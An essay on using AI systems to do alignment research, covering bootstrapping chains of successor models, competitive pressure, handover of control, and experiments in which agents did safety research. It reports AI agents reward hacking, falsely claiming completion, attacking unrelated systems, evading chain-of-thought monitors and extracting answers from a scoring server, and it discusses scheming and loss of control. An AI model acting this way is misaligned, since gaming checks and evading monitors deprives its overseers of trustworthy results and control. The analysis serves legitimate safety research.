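# Leaving superintelligence safety to AI researchers, and why competing developers may not slow down

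## The two questions: can AI do the safety research, and will there be time for it

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching it. It is a research problem because developers train modern AI systems on data and scored attempts at tasks, rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and a system may end up pursuing something its developers did not intend. Researchers worry most about this with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, because people might be unable to correct such a system once it had gone wrong.

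One proposal for aligning superintelligence is to have AI systems do a growing share of the alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, call it a leading proposal and then criticise it at length. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wants to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance alignment as well as AI in general, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

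Whether anyone should rely on the proposal depends on two questions. Can AI systems do this research well enough for people to trust the result? And will competing companies leave enough time for it?

### What failures of alignment look like

Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that in 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and that were irrelevant to their task. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, so he has an interest in how people see the episode, but he adds that similar, milder incidents happened at Anthropic.

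Cutting the agents off from the internet might have prevented the attack without changing what they were trying to do. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of superintelligent systems, distinguishes control, the problem of containing or switching off a system more capable than its keepers, from alignment, the problem of what goals the system has. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut off internet access before it resumed training its most capable systems. This control measure may be sensible, but it does not solve the alignment problem.

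Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. For example, developers usually score code by running tests on it, and a model can pass without solving the problem by writing code that recognises the tests or by altering them. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These are not rates for everyday use, since an impossible task leaves no honest way to succeed, but they suggest what to expect when a research problem turns out to be harder than the people who set it believed.

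Scheming is a graver failure. Bowkis and colleagues say an agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, which a model that merely cheats on a test need not be doing. Suppose a developer asks a model to write safety tests for its successor. A careless model might write weak tests, but a scheming model would write tests it expected the successor to pass whatever the successor's aims were, and would describe them as rigorous. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) uses a related term, "deceptive alignment", for a model that appears aligned during evaluation but pursues different goals once deployed. Some writers reserve "scheming" for models that behave well during training in order to gain power later. The broader sense is more useful here, because a model could spoil safety research for any hidden aim, not only power.

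Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that human intentions and values are too unstable to serve as a target for alignment. He also expects much of the harm from AI to come from the interactions of many people and machines, which could go badly even if each machine were aligned. Defining alignment by what developers intend, rather than by human values at large, reduces the first problem but doesn't remove it, since a company's intentions can be vague too. His second objection stands, because even if we knew for certain that one model was aligned, we would know little about how an economy full of such models would behave.

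### Superintelligence, and AI that builds AI

The idea of superintelligence goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage. At an AI company today, a superintelligence could take over the research and do it better than the entire staff.

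Definitions of superintelligence vary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, imagine a system perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. They distinguish it from artificial general intelligence, which would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, requires only superhuman performance "in several domains", a standard that a program able to beat every human at chess, shogi and Go would arguably meet. The definition matters to anyone reading a company's promises, because a method that controls a superhuman game-player may not help control a system that outthinks its makers at everything.

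Good's chain of machines is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that the idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but that the programming, mathematical and research abilities of current systems have made it plausible. People use the term for quite different degrees of automation. The Indian Express reserves it for AI that designs its successor with no human involvement, whereas Amodei applies it to AI's growing ability to build the next generation and says that it is already starting across the industry. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, opposes handing AI control over the development of its successors but defends using AI to improve AI as a longstanding practice.

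AI systems already do part of their developers' research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

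### Why nobody claims to have solved the problem

The work that METR measured is largely capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, such as score higher on a set of mathematics problems. Alignment research tries to make them safer, for example by finding out whether a model will admit its own mistakes. The same engineers or AI agents might do either job, but Bowkis and colleagues point to a difference in the feedback they get. In capability research, people train a model, measure it against a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers most need to know whether the model will act against its developers' wishes once it is in use, and they cannot measure that beforehand. They have to work with stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the system they care about.

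This gap becomes severe for a superintelligence, because a developer cannot put one in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. If the safety assessment was too optimistic, the developer might find out only after releasing the system, when it could be too late to repair the mistake. Most fields can correct their mistakes after making them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's 1905 theory made them give it up, and the error did no great damage in the meantime.

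People may also be unable to judge the work of a system much cleverer than they are. A proposed solution to alignment could depend on concepts that no human reviewer has, which would make any flaws hard to find. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* cites evidence that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models. But Bowkis and colleagues observe that researchers can so far test their methods reliably only on systems weaker than humans, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch because they write out their intentions in their chain of thought, the text a model produces while working on a problem.

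Even that advantage may be shrinking. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the safety document that OpenAI published with its newest model in November 2026. In some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading human monitoring of its chain of thought, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. A clean test result is therefore less informative to the developer than it used to be, though these findings are some way short of evidence of scheming.

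The size of the danger is disputed. Rendall and colleagues hold that humanity could lose control of its future to such systems, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many estimates have since become much earlier. Rendall and colleagues also report sceptics' arguments, including that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything. Salvaggio regards recursive self-improvement as speculative and the intelligence explosion as one of the promises of an AI boom. By contrast, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the speed-up at Anthropic compounds. She calls this a naive extrapolation, and it depends mostly on the assumption that the speed-up will compound.

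The disagreement is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Readers who side with the sceptics have less reason to hurry, but anyone who gives the shorter estimates even some weight has to ask how much safety research developers can finish in the time left.

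### How the two questions connect

Competition may leave too little time for this plan. Each generation of AI helps to align and assess the next, and each step takes time. Suppose two companies both need six months to build a new model. One then spends another six months checking it before using it to build a successor, while the other spends two. After two years, the careful company has finished two generations and its rival three. The careful company must either accept falling behind or cut its checks, unless something outside the two companies makes its rival check for just as long. If the plan only works with six months of checking and competition leaves time for two, it will fail however good the AI researchers are.

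The value of extra time also depends on whether researchers can use it well. Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers they worry about now, and that an extra year or two would be far more valuable today. But the AI systems that might do alignment research can also do capability research, so the progress that makes the plan feasible may also shorten the time available for it.

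It is hard to say from first principles whether rivals would wait. Rendall and colleagues, who write mainly about the United States and China, warn that striving to be first risks a race to the bottom on safety. Conitzer briefly uses game theory to analyze a party's decision whether to start recursive self-improvement while another party faces the same decision. He argues that there are not yet clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. The companies' conduct is mixed evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have each said that pacing development would make sense, yet Bloomberg describes them as locked in a "heated battle" for business customers. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses Anthropic of recklessness, even though its chief executive called for the slowdown.

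A legislator weighing a law, or a director whose board must approve the next training run, has to decide whether to rely on a plan like this. They will rarely be able to repeat the research, so they have to make a series of judgements instead. It makes sense to start with what the developers promise, because if a promise is vague, nobody can tell whether it has been broken, and it can't reassure anyone. The next judgements are whether to trust the AI systems' research that people can check against a score, whether to trust the research that no score can check, and whether the AI researchers might themselves be misaligned. If the work still looks trustworthy, the next question is whether it keeps pace with capability research. The remaining questions are about the companies: whether rivals would slow down without outside help, what they did when they tried, and which measures could provide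 enough time if they would not.

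## Stating the plan: each generation of AI helps to align the next

### From a research proposal to company policy

In 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed that the field aim for a "minimal viable product", the business term for the simplest version of a product still worth having. For alignment, this would be an AI system just trustworthy and capable enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. Leike suspected that humans might never fully solve alignment on their own, and thought a good research assistant was a more realistic goal. The assistant would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, and it could be useful without internet access. He acknowledged that it might speed up general AI progress even more than alignment research.

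The proposal became company policy in July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence. It planned to have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside a model. It also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

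Outsiders could have checked this promise. OpenAI set a four-year deadline, ending in mid-2027, and said that success would include convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that the team had solved the problem. But OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, less than a year after announcing it, so no specific team is now responsible for meeting the deadline. *The Breaking Point* (2025) recounts that Leike moved to Anthropic, where he said his new team would continue "the superalignment mission", including automated alignment research.

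The leading developers still hold looser versions of the plan. OpenAI now aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, whereas the deadline it set in 2023 was for solving alignment. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind plans to use AI to help humans oversee sufficiently powerful systems. It thinks such systems could plausibly exist by 2030, so it concentrates on safeguards that it could add quickly to current training methods. Amodei, in a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi in December 2026, calls AI "an incredibly valuable tool" for alignment research but says developers must use it with caution because they may be unable to trust its work. This is sensible, but the statement sets no standard for judging whether Anthropic has been cautious enough.

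### How one generation aligns the next

Bowkis and colleagues describe a generic version of the plan. Suppose a developer has an AI system, Agent 0, and good evidence that it is not scheming. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on ways to align a more capable successor, Agent 1. They might develop training methods, write honesty tests or try to provoke Agent 1 into misbehaving. The researchers then combine all the evidence into an overall safety assessment, a single estimate of how likely Agent 1 is to be safe. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, and its copies help to align Agent 2. The steps repeat, with AI systems doing a larger share of the research each time, a process researchers call bootstrapping.

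Bowkis and colleagues use "safe" here to mean that the successor is not scheming. They add that if Agent 1 will also do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent 2. Even an entirely honest model could produce work that nobody could evaluate, leaving the developer with no sound basis for the next step.

The plan relies on each generation being only slightly more capable than the last. People may be unable to align a system far more capable than they are, but Agent 5 might be able to align Agent 6 if the gap between them is small. A developer cannot be sure of keeping the gaps small, though, because a new training method may produce a bigger jump than anyone expected.

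The human researchers' job changes over time. At first they choose the research directions and write the safety assessment themselves, while AI systems run experiments, build test environments and monitor other models. Later the AI systems invent new lines of research and new ways to measure progress, and increasingly write the assessments too. Bowkis and colleagues compare the people at this stage to a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants. Funders can do this reasonably well when they have other experts to consult, but here the leading experts would be the AI systems whose work the humans are evaluating.

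Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on the company's alignment blog, suggests that developers need not solve alignment before building early human-level systems such as Agent 0. They could concentrate instead on safeguards that catch and correct a misaligned model, much as bumpers on a bowling lane keep the ball out of the gutter. This makes the chain much easier to start, but the plan then depends on noticing misalignment in time, which gets harder as models get better at recognising tests.

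### The case for relying on AI researchers

There are few experienced alignment researchers, and it takes years to train more. If an AI system could do their job, a developer could expand alignment research just by paying for the computing power to run more copies. If 1,000 copies worked around the clock at the pace of a good human researcher, in one week they would put in about as many hours as a person working 40 hours a week does in 80 years. The real gain would be smaller, because some experiments take weeks to run and many questions can't be tackled until earlier ones are answered, but even a small fraction of that gain would transform such a small field.

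The first system also only needs to be about as good as a top human researcher, so nobody has to align a superintelligence directly, and people have long experience judging their peers' research. While at OpenAI, Leike told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. In his 2022 proposal, he had imagined sampling a million alignment ideas from a model and keeping the best. He had also pointed out that if people could not recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they would have trouble adopting good proposals from humans too. But someone who picks the most convincing of a million proposals is also picking the one whose mistakes are hardest to see, which is not a problem when a colleague brings in a single idea.

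The strongest argument for this plan is that humans alone may be too slow. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes two feedback loops, one in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI and another in which they speed up the work of making it safe. If the first loop speeds up sharply while safety work still depends on a limited number of people, he expects disaster, unless safety turns out to need little work or developers hold back capabilities for a long time. Anyone who rejects using AI for alignment research therefore has to explain how people will do the work in time or stop the first loop.

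### Carlsmith's argument for doing the checkable work first

Carlsmith borrows Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) but sets a higher standard for it. His MVP is AI labour that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that developers should aim for this even if they believe humans could align superintelligence alone. Building the MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could do the same job. So if humans could succeed alone, they could also build the MVP and then have its help with the rest. They might be able to build the MVP even if they couldn't align superintelligence alone.

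This is a good argument that the AI route is possible whenever the human one is, but it doesn't show that the AI route is safer. Human researchers working for fifty years would make plenty of mistakes, but they wouldn't have to decide whether to believe an enormous amount of machine-written research. The AI route looks better mainly because nobody expects developers to wait fifty years. Carlsmith considers long pauses as an alternative but thinks it unwise to count on them.

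He worries less about whether AI systems will be able to do alignment research than about whether developers will get good work out of them. An AI system capable of taking control from humans would probably be capable of expert alignment research too, and would eventually need to align its own successors. So somebody would probably have had systems able to do the research for at least some time before things went badly wrong. But developers might still fail to get good research from these systems. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train on, and developers may not bother with the tedious engineering that makes AI good at a particular job. Above all, they may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, in which case they can neither train a system to produce it nor trust what they get.

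A person can judge research by its output or by the process that produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a textbook on string theory. A physicist could judge the output by checking the equations. Someone who knew no physics could judge the process by asking about the authors' reputations and whether other physicists had reviewed the book. Most people do some of both. A manager who reviews an employee's code might catch honest mistakes but miss a deliberately hidden bug, so the manager also relies on having no reason to suspect the employee. People usually have much better evidence about whether to trust their colleagues than about whether to trust an AI system.

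Carlsmith suggests judging outputs with scalable oversight, meaning methods that let weaker supervisors evaluate the work of stronger systems. For example, developers could break a hard question into easier parts, or have two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. He is unsure how far this can go. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, however cleverly the task was divided. He points out that the first AI researchers would be at the level of human experts, so the experts supervising them would be in a far better position than the online workers.

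Developers could judge the process by studying how a model's good behaviour carries over from easy problems to hard ones. Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three. They could train a model on level one and test it on level two, which would give some evidence of how it would do on level three. This method fails if the model is scheming, because it could do honest work at the levels people can mark but not at level three. Researchers would then need to look inside the model for its motives, which Carlsmith treats as promising but unproven.

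He then sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some research, the goal is to improve a number, such as a model's score on a benchmark. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, in which researchers argue about what an experiment means but can run another to find out. He calls alignment research of this sort empirical. In one such study, researchers trained a model on insecure code and found that it became misaligned in other ways. Empirical alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can inspect every part of a model and repeat experiments at computer speed.

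Conceptual research is different because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy and long-range forecasting, and in alignment he includes overall safety strategies and proposals that nobody can test yet. Einstein's theory of relativity was highly original, but it does not count as conceptual research in this sense because it made predictions that physicists could test. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating ordinary science but a weak record with conceptual research, where disagreements persist for generations.

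His main recommendation is therefore that developers automate empirical research first, then use much of it to learn how to evaluate conceptual research. For instance, they could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialties could use the model to reproduce those results. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helped people find them. They could also ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ended. Somebody knows the answer in each case, so researchers can measure whether a method of evaluation works before using it on questions that nobody can answer yet.

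The obvious objection is that this plan is circular. If developers need conceptual advances to build a trustworthy AI researcher, they cannot get those advances from that researcher. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that more of the current kind of empirical work will be enough for the first system, but he admits it might not be. He also accepts that assessing that system's safety is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine very different pieces of evidence into one judgement. Human researchers would have to make that judgement largely themselves. I. J. Good's chain of machines did not have this difficulty at the start, because anyone can tell whether a machine designs better machines.

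### Which alignment tasks are crisp and which are fuzzy

A crisp task is one whose success people can verify and on which experts agree, while a fuzzy task has no clear criteria of success. This distinction differs from Carlsmith's, since much empirical research involves fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a surprising result means. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, although it is hard to specify exactly what makes the answer right. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, because training on that judgement would teach a model the same flaws.

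The table sorts six tasks that alignment researchers do.

| Task | Crisp or fuzzy | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem about an oversight method | Crisp | Mathematicians can check each step. |
| Write the code for an honesty experiment | Mostly crisp | People can run the code and compare it with the design. |
| Lower a model's measured rate of reward hacking | Crisp as a number, fuzzy as a safety result | The rate either falls or it doesn't, but cheating that the measure misses may remain. |
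| Search for situations in which a model misbehaves | Mixed | A blatant failure is easy to recognise, but somebody has to decide where to look. |
| Decide what an experiment on a weak model implies about a stronger one | Fuzzy and hard to supervise | Experts can disagree, and testing the answer directly may be unsafe. |
| Combine all the evidence into an overall safety assessment | Fuzzy and hard to supervise | Several tests may share one hidden flaw. |

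The third task is easy to misjudge. Carlsmith cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model for showing bad intentions in its chain of thought. The model kept reward hacking but hid its intentions, so a developer who measured only the chain of thought would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

So the share of alignment research that AI does is a poor guide to how much people are relying on it. A company where AI wrote all the code but people made every important judgement could truthfully report that AI did 90% of the work, while a company that let AI write its safety assessment could report only 50%. Leike has posted on X that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. His team therefore started its automated researchers on scalable oversight, hoping that progress there would let them take on fuzzier problems. This is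 close to the order Carlsmith recommends.

### How small risks add up over the chain

Because the plan repeats the safety assessment at each step, even a fairly reliable assessment may not be reliable enough. Suppose that at each step there is a 5% chance that the assessment clears a misaligned successor. This could happen if one successor in five were misaligned and the assessment missed a quarter of those. If the steps are independent, the chance that all six assessments avoid this error is 0.95^6, or about 74%, so there is about a 26% chance that at least one misaligned successor is cleared. To bring that down to 5%, the developer would have to cut the risk at each step to about 0.85%, or roughly one in 120.

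The 5% is only an illustration, and the risk probably wouldn't stay the same at every step. Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to become harder to supervise as AI systems produce more complex work. If the risk began at 1% and doubled with each step, the chance of at least one wrong assessment in six steps would be about 51%. A developer that made no wrong assessments in the first four steps would still have a 43% chance of making one in the last two. Early successes would therefore be weak evidence about the later steps, which involve the most dangerous systems.

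The steps are unlikely to be independent either. The agents at successive stages may share training data and methods, and the people reviewing them may share biases. In the extreme case, one blind spot affects every assessment, so all six are right or wrong together. The chance of any error then falls from 26% to 5%, but any error means that all six assessments are wrong and nobody further along the chain can notice. With independent errors, the researchers assessing Agent 4 would at least have a chance of discovering that Agent 3 was misaligned.

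A wrong assessment can also lead to others, because a misaligned agent that the developer has cleared will help to assess the next one. This doesn't change the 26%, since the effect begins only after the first mistake, but it makes the damage much greater. If every assessment after the first mistake is also wrong, a chain that fails contains between three and four wrong assessments on average, compared with just over one if the errors are independent.

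The chain would not necessarily end in catastrophe 26% of the time, because developers might catch the misaligned system in use and withdraw it, or it might do little harm. But it is not enough to ask whether a developer's next model is probably safe, because the whole plan depends on every assessment in it, including those that AI systems will write years from now.

### How much to hand over

By the last steps, people might be making few of the decisions. People now publicly disagree about whether to allow this, and "handover" and "handoff" can mean several things in that dispute. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes giving AI systems a position of trust from letting them make the decisions. In its analogy, a child king has a Grand Vizier who runs the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. Similarly,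 a company could still have a person sign every safety assessment long after its staff could no longer disagree with one.

People can also hand over only part of the work. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses deferring to AI on some tasks that are hard to check while people keep doing the other work themselves. Carlsmith likewise says that an alignment MVP need not involve a handoff, his term for humans no longer playing a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. People could let AI researchers work at full speed, review the results as they come out and step in only when they see a problem. That would avoid most of the delay, but it works only if people can spot the problems.

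*The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that Mowshowitz attributes to Dean Ball, says that many people in the industry privately expect humans to give up their primacy to AI. OpenAI published it with a note that the views are the author's own. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do almost everything better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI, and competitors then have to do the same. Ball thinks this outcome would be bad and could happen without anyone choosing it. A company would face the same pressure to remove a human reviewer who delayed a new model by a month.

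Hardly any leaders at AI companies publicly defend a handover to AI. Leike has disavowed Ball's "silent consensus", according to thezvi. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman strongly disagree with a gradual handover of control, and that Altman thinks companies must guard against both accidental and deliberate transfers. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as saying that "we should not be okay" with a handover of society to AI. Amodei calls turning over governance to AI a terrible idea.

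These statements are mostly about who should run society and do not settle who should run alignment research. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) described OpenAI's original plan as building a trustworthy AI researcher and "using it to solve the rest of the problem", which left open how much people would still do. In the more explicit version that Bowkis and colleagues examine, humans hand over primary responsibility for the research once AI systems outperform them at all the relevant tasks. Someone could favour this handover and still want elected governments to make every political decision.

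Amodei draws this distinction himself and has mixed views about automating particular kinds of work. He says Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for its Claude models to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, "without meaningful human supervision or understanding". That rules out the most extreme arrangement, but what else it rules out depends largely on what counts as "meaningful". In 2024, international scientists suggested a red line under which no AI system should improve itself or another without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear there too. For example, a manager could satisfy the requirement for explicit approval by approving a 500-page assessment after reading only the summary.

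Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, describes in *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) how a misaligned system that does AI research could pass its misalignment on to its successors. The developer would then lose control of systems more capable than the one that first went wrong. The map assumes a system that is already misaligned and inclined to scheme, so it doesn't show how likely this is. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo has since warned about handoff directly and wants governments to find out quickly how much of the development process companies have automated. That information would be useful whatever one thinks of the risk, because without it outsiders cannot tell whether a company that publicly rejects handoff is carrying it out.

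Mowshowitz is unconvinced by the executives' assurances. He dislikes the idea of letting AI take charge, but he thinks every proposed alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all. Because he argues by elimination, a single workable alternative would refute him. He discusses a proposal from Boaz Barak, in which humans stay in control by using aligned AI systems to monitor others and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz, this would require a cap on the rate of AI progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

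## Testing AI researchers on safety problems that have a score

Carlsmith's advice to automate the checkable research first is fairly easy to test by giving AI agents a safety problem with a numerical score and seeing how far they raise the score. Between March and August 2026, Anthropic and researchers in its fellowship programme published three experiments of this kind. They are some of the best evidence that AI systems can do useful alignment research, although Anthropic benefits if its models look like good researchers. In a fourth experiment, led by a group more sceptical of automated research, agents worked on open-ended questions that had no score and did badly.

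### A weak model teaches a stronger one

If people train AI systems more capable than themselves, some of the corrections they give will be wrong. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by using a weak model in place of the humans. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. If the stronger model only learns to copy the labels, it will repeat the mistakes. But it may be able to draw on its earlier training to avoid some of them and become more accurate than the labels.

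Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested whether AI agents could find better ways to train the strong model. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. This compares the student's score with the weak teacher's score and with a ceiling, which is the score the strong model would get if it trained on correct labels:

PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

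Suppose the teacher picks the better of two chatbot answers 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% after training on correct labels. A student that reaches 70% using the teacher's labels has recovered half of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. A PGR of 0.97 means that the student closed 97% of the gap. In the example above, the humans' student would answer 64.6% of the questions correctly and the agents' student 79.4%.

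Each agent had a workspace for running experiments, a forum for sharing results with the others, and access to a server that returned a PGR for any predictions the agent submitted. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, explains that each agent also began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight to give each training example. When the researchers left these suggestions out, the agents soon settled on the same few ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human figure. In trial runs, agents did worse when made to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could not try a small experiment before committing to a large one.

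The comparison with people favors the agents. Two people working twelve hours a day for a week put in 168 hours, about a fifth of the agents' total. They also tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Wen and colleagues concede that the test set had in effect become a practice set, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. Even so, $18,000 is a small price for closing most of the gap. The researchers also report that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have.

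The agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In a mathematics version of the task, where the student had to judge whether an answer was correct, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it used that rule and ignored the teacher. In a coding version, agents wrote tests and ran the code to check whether it worked, without using the teacher or the student. Some agents trained many models that differed only in their random starting settings, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation.

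Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent would change its prediction for one question, leave the rest alone and submit again. If the PGR rose, the new prediction was right. Wen and colleagues tried limiting submissions, but this stopped the cheating only when they allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. At looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it found cheating.

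The researchers ran the main competition on chat data, which was harder to game, and used mathematics and coding to test whether the winning methods worked elsewhere. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it scored about double the human baseline. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the record. This result is therefore weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97, which they do not report testing in production. They suspect that they set the experiment up poorly,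 since they tried only one simple way of drawing out the strong model's own opinions. They may be right, but until somebody repeats the test, success has been shown only with a small student model, one with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

### From one failure to ten

Other experiments gave agents the more routine job of fixing a known fault in a model. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that needs only one example of the bad behaviour to start. It invents variations that might provoke the same behaviour, along with harmless requests that resemble them, and retrains the model to handle both properly. It then adjusts the mix of training data over 30 rounds.

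A small open model's failure rate fell from 68% to 42% on an outside test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its score for political neutrality rose from 46% to 70% on another outside test, and its general ability barely changed. The agent had much less success with a second model, which lost other skills so easily that most of the training had to go toward preserving them.

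The first model failed about 5% of the time on sycophancy tests that the agent had generated itself and kept out of training, but about 40% of the time on the outside test. The two tests count sycophancy differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, a company that looked only at the agent's own tests would have thought the problem was nearly gone.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, went further and gave agents ten failures to fix, using outside benchmarks from the start. The failures included sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and "prompt injection", in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document. The agents worked on small open models with two to seven billion parameters.

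Four agents first surveyed the literature on a failure. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on it for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before getting any results. A monitoring model checked the code against the rules, which banned training examples from stronger models and any use of benchmark data. The agent then trained the target model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result and posted it on a shared leaderboard. Because agents had to submit a trained model rather than a list of predictions, they could not find the right answers by changing one prediction at a time.

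The score resembles PGR, except that the ceiling is a perfect mark. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect mark a method closes. They then combined the shares from three to five benchmarks by geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 63%. One benchmark with no improvement makes the whole score zero.

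According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues then ran three further checks:

- They withheld one benchmark for each failure and never told the agents about it. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten. Some of these benchmarks were close relatives of the ones the agents knew about, such as new games from the same collection, while others used a different dataset or format.
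- They audited the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour over several turns and a judge model rates the worst of what happens. The agents' methods did better than no training for almost every failure and length of conversation. This is the stronger check, because the researchers had used the withheld benchmark to choose which leading method to audit.
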